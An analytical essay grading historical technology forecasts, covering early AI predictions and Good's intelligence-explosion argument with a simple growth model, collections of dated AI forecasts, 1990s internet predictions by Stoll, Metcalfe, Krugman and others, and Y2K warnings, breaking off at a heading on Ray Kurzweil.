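Simon's forecast about jobs came out well. The number of Americans at work rose from about 66 million in 1960 to 107 million in 1985, and machines did remain clumsy in rough surroundings. But the machines he had in mind did not exist, so the figures don't test his reasoning about what happens once they do. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people any minimum level of pay, which matters more as machines get cheaper.

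### Minsky's generation and a disputed quotation

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was more confident, writing that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant 1992 to 1997. His description fits 2026 much better than either of those years, so the forecast was about thirty years early.

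A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then teach itself, reach genius level within months and soon after have incalculable powers. Other researchers supposedly thought this a little optimistic and predicted it would take fifteen years.

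Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

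Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so his recollection may be too favorable to himself. Still, the Life quotation shouldn't count against him. His failed 1967 forecast doesn't depend on Darrach's reporting, because it appears in Minsky's own book.

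### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of the period. In 1965 he wrote a report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also end in disappointment. He also thought decent chess programs were a long way off.

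Dreyfus's main objections concerned how people understand language and recognise objects. Human language is full of ambiguity, which people resolve from context without noticing. A standard example of the time was "The box was in the pen", where the reader has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing implements. People recognise objects by processes they can't describe, so a programmer can't simply write down the rules. The AI programs of the 1960s worked almost entirely by manipulating symbols according to written rules. A year after Dreyfus's report, a US government advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was about to, and the government stopped paying for translation research.

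Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but that he took his conclusions too far. He suggested that computers might be near their limits. He thought researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines and should, in the long run, think about "non-digital automata". Digital machines have since passed most of the limits he described. A program beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and in 2011 an IBM system won the quiz show Jeopardy!, whose clues depend on wordplay. Language models now routinely use context to interpret ambiguous sentences.

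How badly this counts against Dreyfus depends on what he was ruling out. Muehlhauser notes that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with symbolic rules. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly says that Dreyfus denied the brain was a rule-following symbolic system but allowed that it might be another sort of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's leading systems are roughly that sort of network, and they learn from examples, so his argument against the method of the 1960s has held up well. But his call for non-digital machines shows that he sometimes meant to rule out digital computers altogether, and that was wrong, because today's systems run on digital chips.

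People inside the field also had doubts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, told a panel in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components would perform a function together and no single part would have an easily described job. This describes artificial neural networks well. At the same event, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

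A reader in 1965 would have had trouble knowing whom to believe, because Dreyfus had no background in computing and was contradicting people who did. Muehlhauser guesses that a careful investigator with more than forty hours to study the question would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky, though he admits that he reads the old papers already knowing what happened.

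### The quiet after 1973

Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. He found that the hype was real but that later writers often exaggerate it, for example by quoting Simon without the passage about jobs or by trusting the Life article. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast of human-level machines, and some of the published forecasts were modest. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a period in which people and computers would think together, before machines could do much on their own, and said it might last ten years or five hundred.

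The one survey from the period also shows more variety than the famous quotations do. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in or near the field about when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group therefore put it after 2022, and they were right. (A table in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives lower percentages for the same poll, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people.)

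After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The earlier failures had embarrassed them. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

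Investors got excited again in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One that configured computer orders saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. At a panel in 1984, near the peak of the boom, senior researchers warned of a coming "AI winter" if expectations ran too high. Most AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s therefore did not promise human-level machines within twenty years, contrary to the common belief that they always have.

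### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, supplied the argument that later forecasters relied on most, but he kept changing his own dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than his central estimate in 1959.

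All of these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but Good's 1965 forecast was a mild failure because he had called the outcome only "more probable than not". If that phrase means 55%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would receive. Good also guessed that the first such machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", an unusually good description of the technology that came to dominate AI half a century later.

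His argument for what would follow is short.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
4. It could design a machine better than itself, the next machine could do the same, and so on.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

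Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the reasoning for the fourth step. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. Chalmers adds the conditions that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops the machines or their owners from using their abilities.

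Even if both conditions are granted, the fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, because an endless series of improvements may not add up to much. If the first machine gains one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two units. Good needed a further premise about how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

### The missing premise

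A simple equation shows how much depends on that premise. Let $A$ be the ability of machines, starting at 1, and suppose that machines do all the work of improving machines:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^p, \qquad A(0) = 1.$$

The exponent $p$ describes how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If $p = 1$, the solution is exponential growth, $A = e^t$. For other values it is

$$A(t) = \bigl[1-(p-1)t\bigr]^{-1/(p-1)}.$$

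| $p$ | $A$ at $t = 0.25$ | $A$ at $t = 0.9$ | Time to reach $A = 1000$ | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.1 | 61 | Percentage growth slows down |
| 1 | 1.28 | 2.5 | 6.9 | Percentage growth stays constant |
| 2 | 1.33 | 10 | 0.999 | Infinite at $t = 1$ |

All three versions contain Good's loop, because in each, better machines make faster progress. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time only when $p$ is above 1, at $t = 1/(p-1)$. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but it could still hold long enough for machines to become far more capable than people. The three curves are nearly the same at the start, so somebody who measured progress up to $t = 0.25$ would have great difficulty telling which curve it was following.

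The equation also doesn't specify the unit of time. If $p = 1$ and the unit is a month, ability grows a thousandfold in seven months, which anyone living through it would call an explosion. If $p = 2$ and the unit is a century, people would have decades to prepare. Good argued that the loop exists, but he didn't establish $p$ or the unit of time.

One later argument supplies a value for $p$. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion". Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. This is growth with $p = 2$. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky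 used a version of this argument to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later disowned both the date and the argument from hardware trends.

The speed explosion assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that good ideas usually become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chip firms kept up with Moore's law only by putting far more labour and money into it. In the equation, if the work needed for each doubling grows in proportion to $A^b$, the exponent falls from 2 to $2-b$. When $b$ is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

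But Thorstad's example is weaker evidence against the speed explosion than it first seems. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, a roughly two-million-fold increase. The work per doubling rose eighteenfold over that range, which makes $b$ only about 0.2 and leaves $p$ at about 1.8. A better objection is that chip designers also have to build factories and run experiments, which take months or years however quickly the designers think.

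*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated the size of the returns as the open problem and used a nuclear reactor as an analogy. In a reactor, each neutron leads to an average of $k$ new neutrons. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same $k$. The time each cycle takes can therefore matter as much as the return.

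Yudkowsky thought high returns were more likely for AI. He argued that evolution had not needed longer and longer to produce each advance in the human brain, and that people could never use their inventions to speed up their own neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software. He also gave the opposing case, that many problems in computing require exponentially more work for linear gains. Neither argument is enough to estimate the size of the returns. AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, so people can begin to measure the returns that Good had to assume.

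Population forecasting shows the risk of estimating $p$ from a fitted curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a formula that corresponds to $p$ of about 2. The formula matched past data well, but it implied that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that day was a little over eight billion. The growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s, for reasons the formula did not include.

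### Vinge's thirty years

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave Good's intelligence explosion a popular name, the technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an article for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

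Vinge based his timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so intelligent machines would appear only after hardware had passed the power of the brain. Chalmers later objected that software was the main bottleneck, which makes hardware trends a poor guide to dates. Vinge also recognized that he could be wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers supposed. In that case, people would see engineers fail to automate chip design and hardware progress begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but total computing power kept growing because manufacturers used more processors in parallel.

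Vinge also argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a government which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. This explains why a ban might fail, but it doesn't support his dates, because it gives no reason to expect the event by 2030 rather than 2130.

Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023 without generally superhuman intelligence, and the human era continued. His wider window, which ends in 2030, has four years left. He was right that it would not happen before 2005, and 2030 is a far more plausible date now than it seemed for most of the time since he wrote. People may still disagree about how to grade the forecast, because Vinge allowed for several routes, including computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, biological improvements to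 the brain, and people working so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a loose enough reading, the event was close in 1993, so a fair grader should require a machine that surpasses people on its own.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

By 2012, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He used the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median when a source reported predictions from several experts. If a forecaster had predicted only a partial AI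 or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He also classified forecasters as experts if they had a background in a field such as AI or software, and as non-experts if they did not, as with journalists.

The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts fifty years apart were common. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem important, and the forecaster will probably retire before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

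They also tested the suggestion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

Later work has cast considerable doubt on the collection. In 2016, Grace traced the likeness between expert and non-expert forecasts to a spreadsheet mistake, so the figures for the two groups should not carry much weight. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only five forecasts came from the early scientists. The compilers belonged to the same social world as the futurists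 and may have found their friends' predictions most easily. They also compiled much of the collection without seeing the original texts, and Muehlhauser often found that original and secondary sources on AI forecasts disagreed.

The collection is therefore poor evidence of how AI researchers as a whole have predicted, though it does show how widely published dates have varied. The twenty-year habit is also an awkward reason for disbelief, because it produces wrong forecasts only until the event is about twenty years away, when they start to be right. Forecasts from 2012 that followed the pattern give dates between 2028 and 2037.

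## The internet as columnists saw it in the 1990s

Unlike the machines Good and Vinge wrote about, the internet already existed when columnists began to argue about it, and anyone with a modem could try it. It had roughly 14 million users in 1993 and 361 million in 2000, according to a Quartz review of forecasts from the mid-1990s, and has since passed five billion. Three of the most quoted writers of the period expected the growth to stop or to matter very little. All three were well informed. One had been online for two decades, one had helped invent the standard office network, and one later won the Nobel prize in economics.

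### Stoll's list of things the internet would never do

Clifford Stoll, a Berkeley astronomer who had tracked down a hacker working for the KGB, published "The Internet? Bah!" in Newsweek on 27 February 1995, just before his book *Silicon Snake Oil* came out. In extracts held in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, he wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no computer network would change how government works. He also scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books, airline tickets and restaurant reservations online.

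He based his predictions on the internet as he found it. Shoppers had no trustworthy way to pay and no salesperson to talk to, nobody edited what people posted, and reading on a screen was unpleasant. Most of this was true in early 1995. But companies could make money by fixing these defects, and some started almost at once. According to The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017), by the end of 1995 Amazon was selling books, Alaska Airlines was selling tickets, and the AltaVista search engine had made it much easier to find things.

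Stoll went further in his book. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) quotes him as writing that video on demand "will remain a dream" and that his telephone would not merge with his computer. He correctly guessed that an electronic book would be a sort of miniature laptop that downloaded its texts, but he dismissed the idea because the existing ones were awful.

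Newsweek itself graded Stoll's essay in 2017 and called it "very, very, very wrong", apart from a couple of fair points about isolation and the lack of human contact. Some of the grading was too harsh. Stoll had doubted telecommuting, and Newsweek wrote that it had fully happened, although only about one American worker in twenty then worked mainly from home. Quartz counts all three of his headline claims as wrong, including the one about teachers, but also says that online learning did not replace classrooms. He was plainly wrong about newspapers, whose circulation has more than halved in most rich countries since 2000.

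Stoll's best passage was about Usenet, a network of public discussion boards. Anyone could post there without going through an editor, so every voice was heard, and Stoll wrote that "when most everyone shouts, few listen". He was at least partly describing what Usenet was already like, though his defenders read the passage as a forecast of social media.

He readily admitted the failure in a 2010 comment, writing "Wrong? Yep." and explaining that he had been trying to counter the many claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems. A reader reposted the comment under Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later*.

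### Metcalfe's collapse

Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet and the founder of the network company 3Com, predicted in the trade paper InfoWorld on 4 December 1995 that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse".

Elon University has most of Metcalfe's reasons on file, and together they form a feedback loop. Investors would notice in January that they were losing money. Users would try the web for a few hours and go back to television, and advertisers would leave with them. Security breaches would drive companies onto private networks. Flat monthly fees could not pay for the capacity that growth required. Each departure would make the internet less useful to those who stayed, because under Metcalfe's law, his own rule, a network's value rises with the square of the number of users. A network that loses half its users would therefore lose three-quarters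 of its value.

Some of the premises were correct. The network had become congested after the verdict in the O. J. Simpson trial, home connections were very slow, and few websites made money. But contrary to the predictions, new users brought in revenue and investment, which paid for more capacity, which attracted more users. Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, told Metcalfe in 1997 that Metcalfe had no clue how capacity and demand affect each other in large networks.

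The column never defined a collapse, and Metcalfe's definition changed. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Metcalfes "imminent death of the internet" prediction*, England (1996) passed on one version, which required more than 50,000 people to lose access for more than an hour. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) used a "gigalapse", a single outage that loses a billion user-hours, which is 20,000 times the earlier threshold. The biggest outage of 1996 that he knew of, at the online service AOL in August, lost 118 million user-hours. (AOL had about six million members and was down for 19 hours, so he seems to have counted every member for the whole outage, even those who would not have been online.) Metcalfe's prediction was therefore right by the first definition but wrong by the second.

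Another engineer, Jerry Scharf, objected to counting AOL at all. He thought an internet collapse should mean that a failure in one network spreads to others, as in an overloaded power grid. That is the fairest reading of "catastrophically collapse", and nothing on that scale happened in 1996. But the fear wasn't absurd, because later in April 1997, the month of their exchange, one small provider's misconfigured router disrupted much of the internet for several hours.

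In a reply to Metcalfe, the consultant Kent England revisited the column and gave him credit for four of its ten subsidiary predictions: disappointed investors, slow progress in digital money and online shopping, trouble with advertising, and phone companies that were slow to invest. This was generous, since England gave the point on advertising right after writing that the prediction didn't seem to be true. The point on shopping was fair for 1996 but would have been wrong a few years later.

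Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. At a web conference in April 1997 he offered to eat a cake decorated to look like it, and the audience booed. He then put the page in a blender with some water and drank it. He told The 1995 Blog that it was the best publicity stunt he ever did (*Prediction of the year, 1995*, 2015). In his 1997 letter he apologised, but wrote that "we were lucky" and that he stood by his story.

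Metcalfe had never expected the internet to stay down. In a March 1996 column, reproduced in Khare (1996), *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*, he endorsed the research firm IDC's forecast that active web users would increase from 8 million in 1995 to more than 200 million in 2000. That forecast was much closer to what happened than his own prediction for the coming year.

### Krugman and the fax machine

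Paul Krugman gave the wrong source for his prediction in 2013. He told Business Insider (*Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*) that it came from a playful piece for the New York Times Magazine's centenary, written as if from 2098. Snopes found that the centenary piece appeared in 1996 and doesn't contain the line. The line comes from *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), a column for the technology magazine The Red Herring. Krugman told Snopes that he couldn't remember writing the column and must have confused the two. The mistake matters because the column was not written as fiction. It ends with six forecasts under Krugman's name, one of which advises readers to sell bonds.

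Krugman's column begins with the futurist Herman Kahn, who in 1967 listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000. Krugman judged that about a third had happened and concluded that technology had disappointed. Information technology employed only 3% or 4% of workers, so he thought its progress could not transform the whole economy. But he also noticed that most of Kahn's correct predictions were in information processing, which was a reason to treat computing as the exception.

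| Krugman's forecast in June 1998 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity will drop sharply | 1998 | It kept growing |
| Inflation will probably exceed 3% | 1999 | Consumer prices rose 2.7% during the year |
| American triumphalism will evaporate | 2000–01 | Shares crashed and a recession followed, but nobody has a measure of triumphalism |
| Internet growth will slow drastically, and its economic impact will prove no greater than the fax machine's | About 2005 | Growth continued; the second half is in dispute |
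| Jobs for IT specialists will turn down, and "information economy" will sound silly | 2008 | The jobs fell after the crash, then passed their old peak |
| Raw materials will run short, as in the 1970s | 2018 | Oil and food prices soared in 2007–08 |

Econlib (2010) also credits him with the forecast about raw materials and marks those on productivity and inflation as wrong.

Krugman expected internet growth to slow because of a flaw in Metcalfe's law: "most people have nothing to say to each other". The law values a network by its number of possible pairs, which is $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ people, or about five quadrillion for 100 million users. If each person cares about only 100 others, then one pair in a million is useful, so Krugman was right that the law greatly overstates a network's value. But each user still has 100 people to talk to, so the total value grows in proportion to $n$ instead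 of $n^2$, and the value to each user doesn't fall as the network grows. This gives people no reason to stop joining, and they also use the internet for much besides talking to one another.

The economic half of the forecast still has defenders. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* called it "completely defensible" because productivity growth had been weak in the internet age. Krugman made a similar case in 2023, citing 25-year growth rates that show no great boom after the internet's rise. He suggested that washing machines may have mattered as much as broadband.

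Weak productivity growth, the basis of this defence, suggests that the internet did less than electricity or the car. But Krugman compared it with the fax machine, and nobody has shown that faxes had an effect of similar size. His date is also a problem. By his own 2023 account, information technology raised growth between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, so a modest boom had already lasted about ten years when the forecast came due. In an earlier interview, quoted by Econlib (2014), he conceded that he had "greatly underestimated" the economic impact of IT. Economists can still argue over how much of that boom came from the internet rather than from cheaper computers. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) says the boom petered out disappointingly early, which is a more defensible position than the one he took in 1998.

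### What the enthusiasts expected

Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of MIT's Media Lab, published *Being Digital* in 1995. His best-known forecast was the "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble for a single reader. Billions of people now get their news from personalised feeds. Negroponte imagined software working on the reader's behalf, but the companies that run the feeds mostly earn their money from advertisers. He also expected digital technology to bring people into greater harmony and nation-states to evaporate. He wrote that nationalism would have no more place in the world than smallpox, but nationalism is still strong thirty years later.

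Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead*, which he wrote with two colleagues at Microsoft, came out in November of the same year. It described a "wallet PC", a pocket computer that would handle messages and schedules, store photographs, show its owner's position on a map and connect wirelessly to a network. The iPhone appeared twelve years later. Gates also expected viewers to choose programmes whenever they liked instead of following a broadcaster's schedule. He reasoned that people who rented films and set their video recorders had already shown that they wanted this, which was a better guide than the quality of the equipment in 1995. (Dan Luu, who thought poorly of the famous futurists, rated Microsoft's leaders of this period much more highly.)

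Gates was less sure who would build all this, but he expected cable and telephone companies to lead in delivering video. The first edition of his book treated the internet mainly as a forerunner of a future "information highway", and he revised it heavily within a year. He also predicted "friction-free capitalism", in which buyers and sellers would find each other directly and middlemen would survive only by adding something useful. Comparing prices did become easy, but Amazon and the app stores became middlemen larger than any before them.

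The most sweeping forecast was "The Long Boom", a Wired cover story of July 1997 in which the futurist Peter Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden predicted 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. Dunn (2022) reviewed the forecast in *The end of the Long Boom*, once the 25 years had passed. The technology predictions held up well. Schwartz and Leyden expected videophones to catch on around 2005 and Intel to make a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, which Dunn says it did in 2005. Their political predictions held up poorly. They expected China to become more democratic as it grew richer, Britain to adopt the euro, and Russia to stop frightening the West.

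Its economic predictions have had mixed results. An extract in Wibbels's *Wired Magazine 1997* says that growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years, which takes about 6% a year. Actual growth from 1997 to 2022 was between 3% and 3.5% a year, so the world economy somewhat more than doubled, whereas it would have quadrupled at 6%. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf lists among the passages that are hard to read today a forecast that American tax revenues would swell by about 2000 and end the deficit. That forecast came true, as the government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001, though it then went back into deficit.

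### The ten spoilers

Schwartz and Leyden added a sidebar of ten things that could cut the boom short, including a new cold war between the United States and China, a Russian kleptocracy, climate change that disrupted the food supply, and a modern influenza epidemic. People now share the list online as an uncannily accurate prediction, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that it is genuine.

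The list is less accurate than its admirers think. Leyden himself wrote in 2022 that all ten items had appeared "in some form", but the original items were more specific. One was a plague that would kill more than 200 million people, about ten times the high estimates of deaths from Covid-19. Another was pollution causing so much cancer that it overwhelmed the health system, which hasn't happened.

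The sidebar also makes the article almost impossible to refute, because together they cover both good and bad outcomes. The article calls itself a scenario and "by no means an outright prediction", according to a quotation on MetaFilter (2001). It gives no probabilities for the spoilers, and any reasonable ones would have weakened the main story. Suppose each spoiler had a 10% chance of happening, independently of the rest. The chance of avoiding all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so a reader who took the sidebar seriously should have considered the boom on the cover less likely than not.

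Leyden judged that the broad story had "pretty much played out". He pointed to four billion internet users, Apple's recovery, China's growth and the stock market, and admitted errors about climate change and a landing on Mars by 2020. Karpf objects that people learn nothing from their predictions if they rework them to seem right all along. Leyden's evidence is indeed nearly all about technology and wealth, while the cover had also promised freedom and a better environment.

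### Products and politics

Forecasts about what people would buy and do online came out very differently from forecasts about what this would do to society.

| Writer | Product or use | Outcome | Political or social effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll | People won't shop online | Wrong within months | Everyone will speak and few will listen | Largely right |
| Negroponte | Personalised news | Right | Nationalism will disappear | Wrong |
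| Gates | A pocket computer with maps, mail and photographs | Right | Middlemen will lose their hold on markets | Mostly wrong |
| Schwartz and Leyden | A billion-transistor chip around 2010 | Right, and too cautious | Russia will settle into a stable market economy from about 2005 | Wrong |

The enthusiasts predicted products well and politics poorly, and Stoll did the reverse. These are selected examples, so we can't calculate a success rate from them, and enthusiasts also made bad product forecasts. Quartz reports that they expected virtual-reality headsets to be common by about 2000 and computers to eliminate paper from offices. Cheap printers and email instead increased office paper use at first.

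Still, there is good reason to expect the difference. A product forecast comes true if any one company makes the product and enough people want it, even if other attempts fail. A forecast that the internet will spread democracy depends on how governments, parties and firms respond, and some of them will use the same technology against democracy. In a discussion with Jackson and Miller, Karpf said that people get the future wrong mainly because they don't consider how those already in power will respond. Jackson made the point against pessimists as well. In 2010 the writer Malcolm Gladwell argued that online networks could not cause serious political change, and the Arab Spring began within months. Enthusiasts then gave the internet credit that belonged largely to people who had been organising for decades.

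### Four thousand predictions that nobody has scored

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* offers a larger sample, which makes it a better test. It holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995, drawn from nearly 500 publications. Researchers and students compiled it in 2003 with support from Pew Research. They spent a month identifying 200 prominent internet figures, then eight months searching for those names in books, periodicals and search engines. They recorded any prediction they found, including those by other people.

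This collection is much better than a list of famous blunders because the compilers did not select for failure, but it has other biases. People whom journalists ignored are mostly missing, and Elon University says Gates and Negroponte are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The compilers also used what they called a subjective judgement to sort speakers into types, such as entrepreneur or research scientist, so comparisons between the types would be unreliable.

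The compilers chose not to mark any prediction as accurate or inaccurate because it was too early to judge most of them, and nobody appears to have scored them systematically since. *Imagining the Internet* (2005), a book by the project's director, Janna Quitney Anderson, revisits some of the forecasts in prose. New Statesman (2016) picked out the funniest, such as web inventor Tim Berners-Lee's hope that his daughter would one day find a roll-up colour screen in her cereal packet. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) checked forecasts against events, but it covered eight trends from later surveys of experts and not the 1990–95 collection.

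Scoring the entries would take work. One essay in the database warned that companies would control information through commercial pressure more than governments would through censorship, that targeted marketing would grow more powerful, and that universal access would become very expensive. The forecast about marketing was right, and the one about access was wrong in most countries. Whether companies or governments have more control depends on the country. A grader could estimate the share of predictions that came true to within about seven percentage points by scoring one randomly chosen prediction from each of 200 speakers. Two people would first have to agree on the criteria, and many of the statements would probably be too vague to score.

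### The bug that people fixed

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900 and might miscalculate interest, reject valid cards or stop. In spring 1998 Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, told a conference that this would disrupt tax collection, air traffic control and the power grid. Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say* (1998) reports that he put the chance of a global recession at 60% and compared it to the one after the 1973 oil shock. He reasoned that losing information could do as much damage as losing oil. *Y2K Alarmist*, from Tony Brown's Journal, records a further forecast that the Dow Jones share index would fall 30% in 1999.

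The Dow rose 25% in 1999, and the world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000. The American recession of 2001 followed the collapse of technology shares and had nothing to do with the Y2K bug.

Yardeni's defenders can reply that governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing faulty code. A post on Mutual Fund Observer's *A Panglossian Market Forecast* says that the repairs "worked perfectly", although it still counts Yardeni's forecast as wrong. The bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

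Italy, Russia and many small businesses started the repairs late and had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But they also tended to depend less on old computer systems than places that did more repairs, and they benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for customers elsewhere. Their experience is evidence against the direst warnings, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

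Yardeni's forecast of a 60% chance of a recession was unconditional, so it can be scored like any other. Repairs to the code were already under way in 1998, and anyone giving that figure had to allow for the chance that they would succeed. A conditional forecast such as "If nobody fixes the code, there will be a recession" can't be scored, because people did fix the code. Yardeni's Brier score is 0.36, which is poor compared with 0.25 for a coin toss, but not disgraceful, since he left a 40% chance of no recession.

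The internet collapse Metcalfe predicted raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. When he wrote in 1997 that everyone had been lucky, the network operator Tim Gibson replied that engineers could now stop working twenty-hour days with "spit and duct tape" to keep the internet running. They would have done that work without his column because their customers were complaining. Most large companies likewise had repair programmes before Yardeni gave a figure, so even if the repairs prevented a recession, his forecast deserves little of the credit.

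## Ray Kurzweil and other professional futurists

Professional futurists predict for a living, in books and paid talks, so they leave many more claims to check than Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman, who all had other jobs. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and whose companies sold early speech-recognition software.

### The law of accelerating returns

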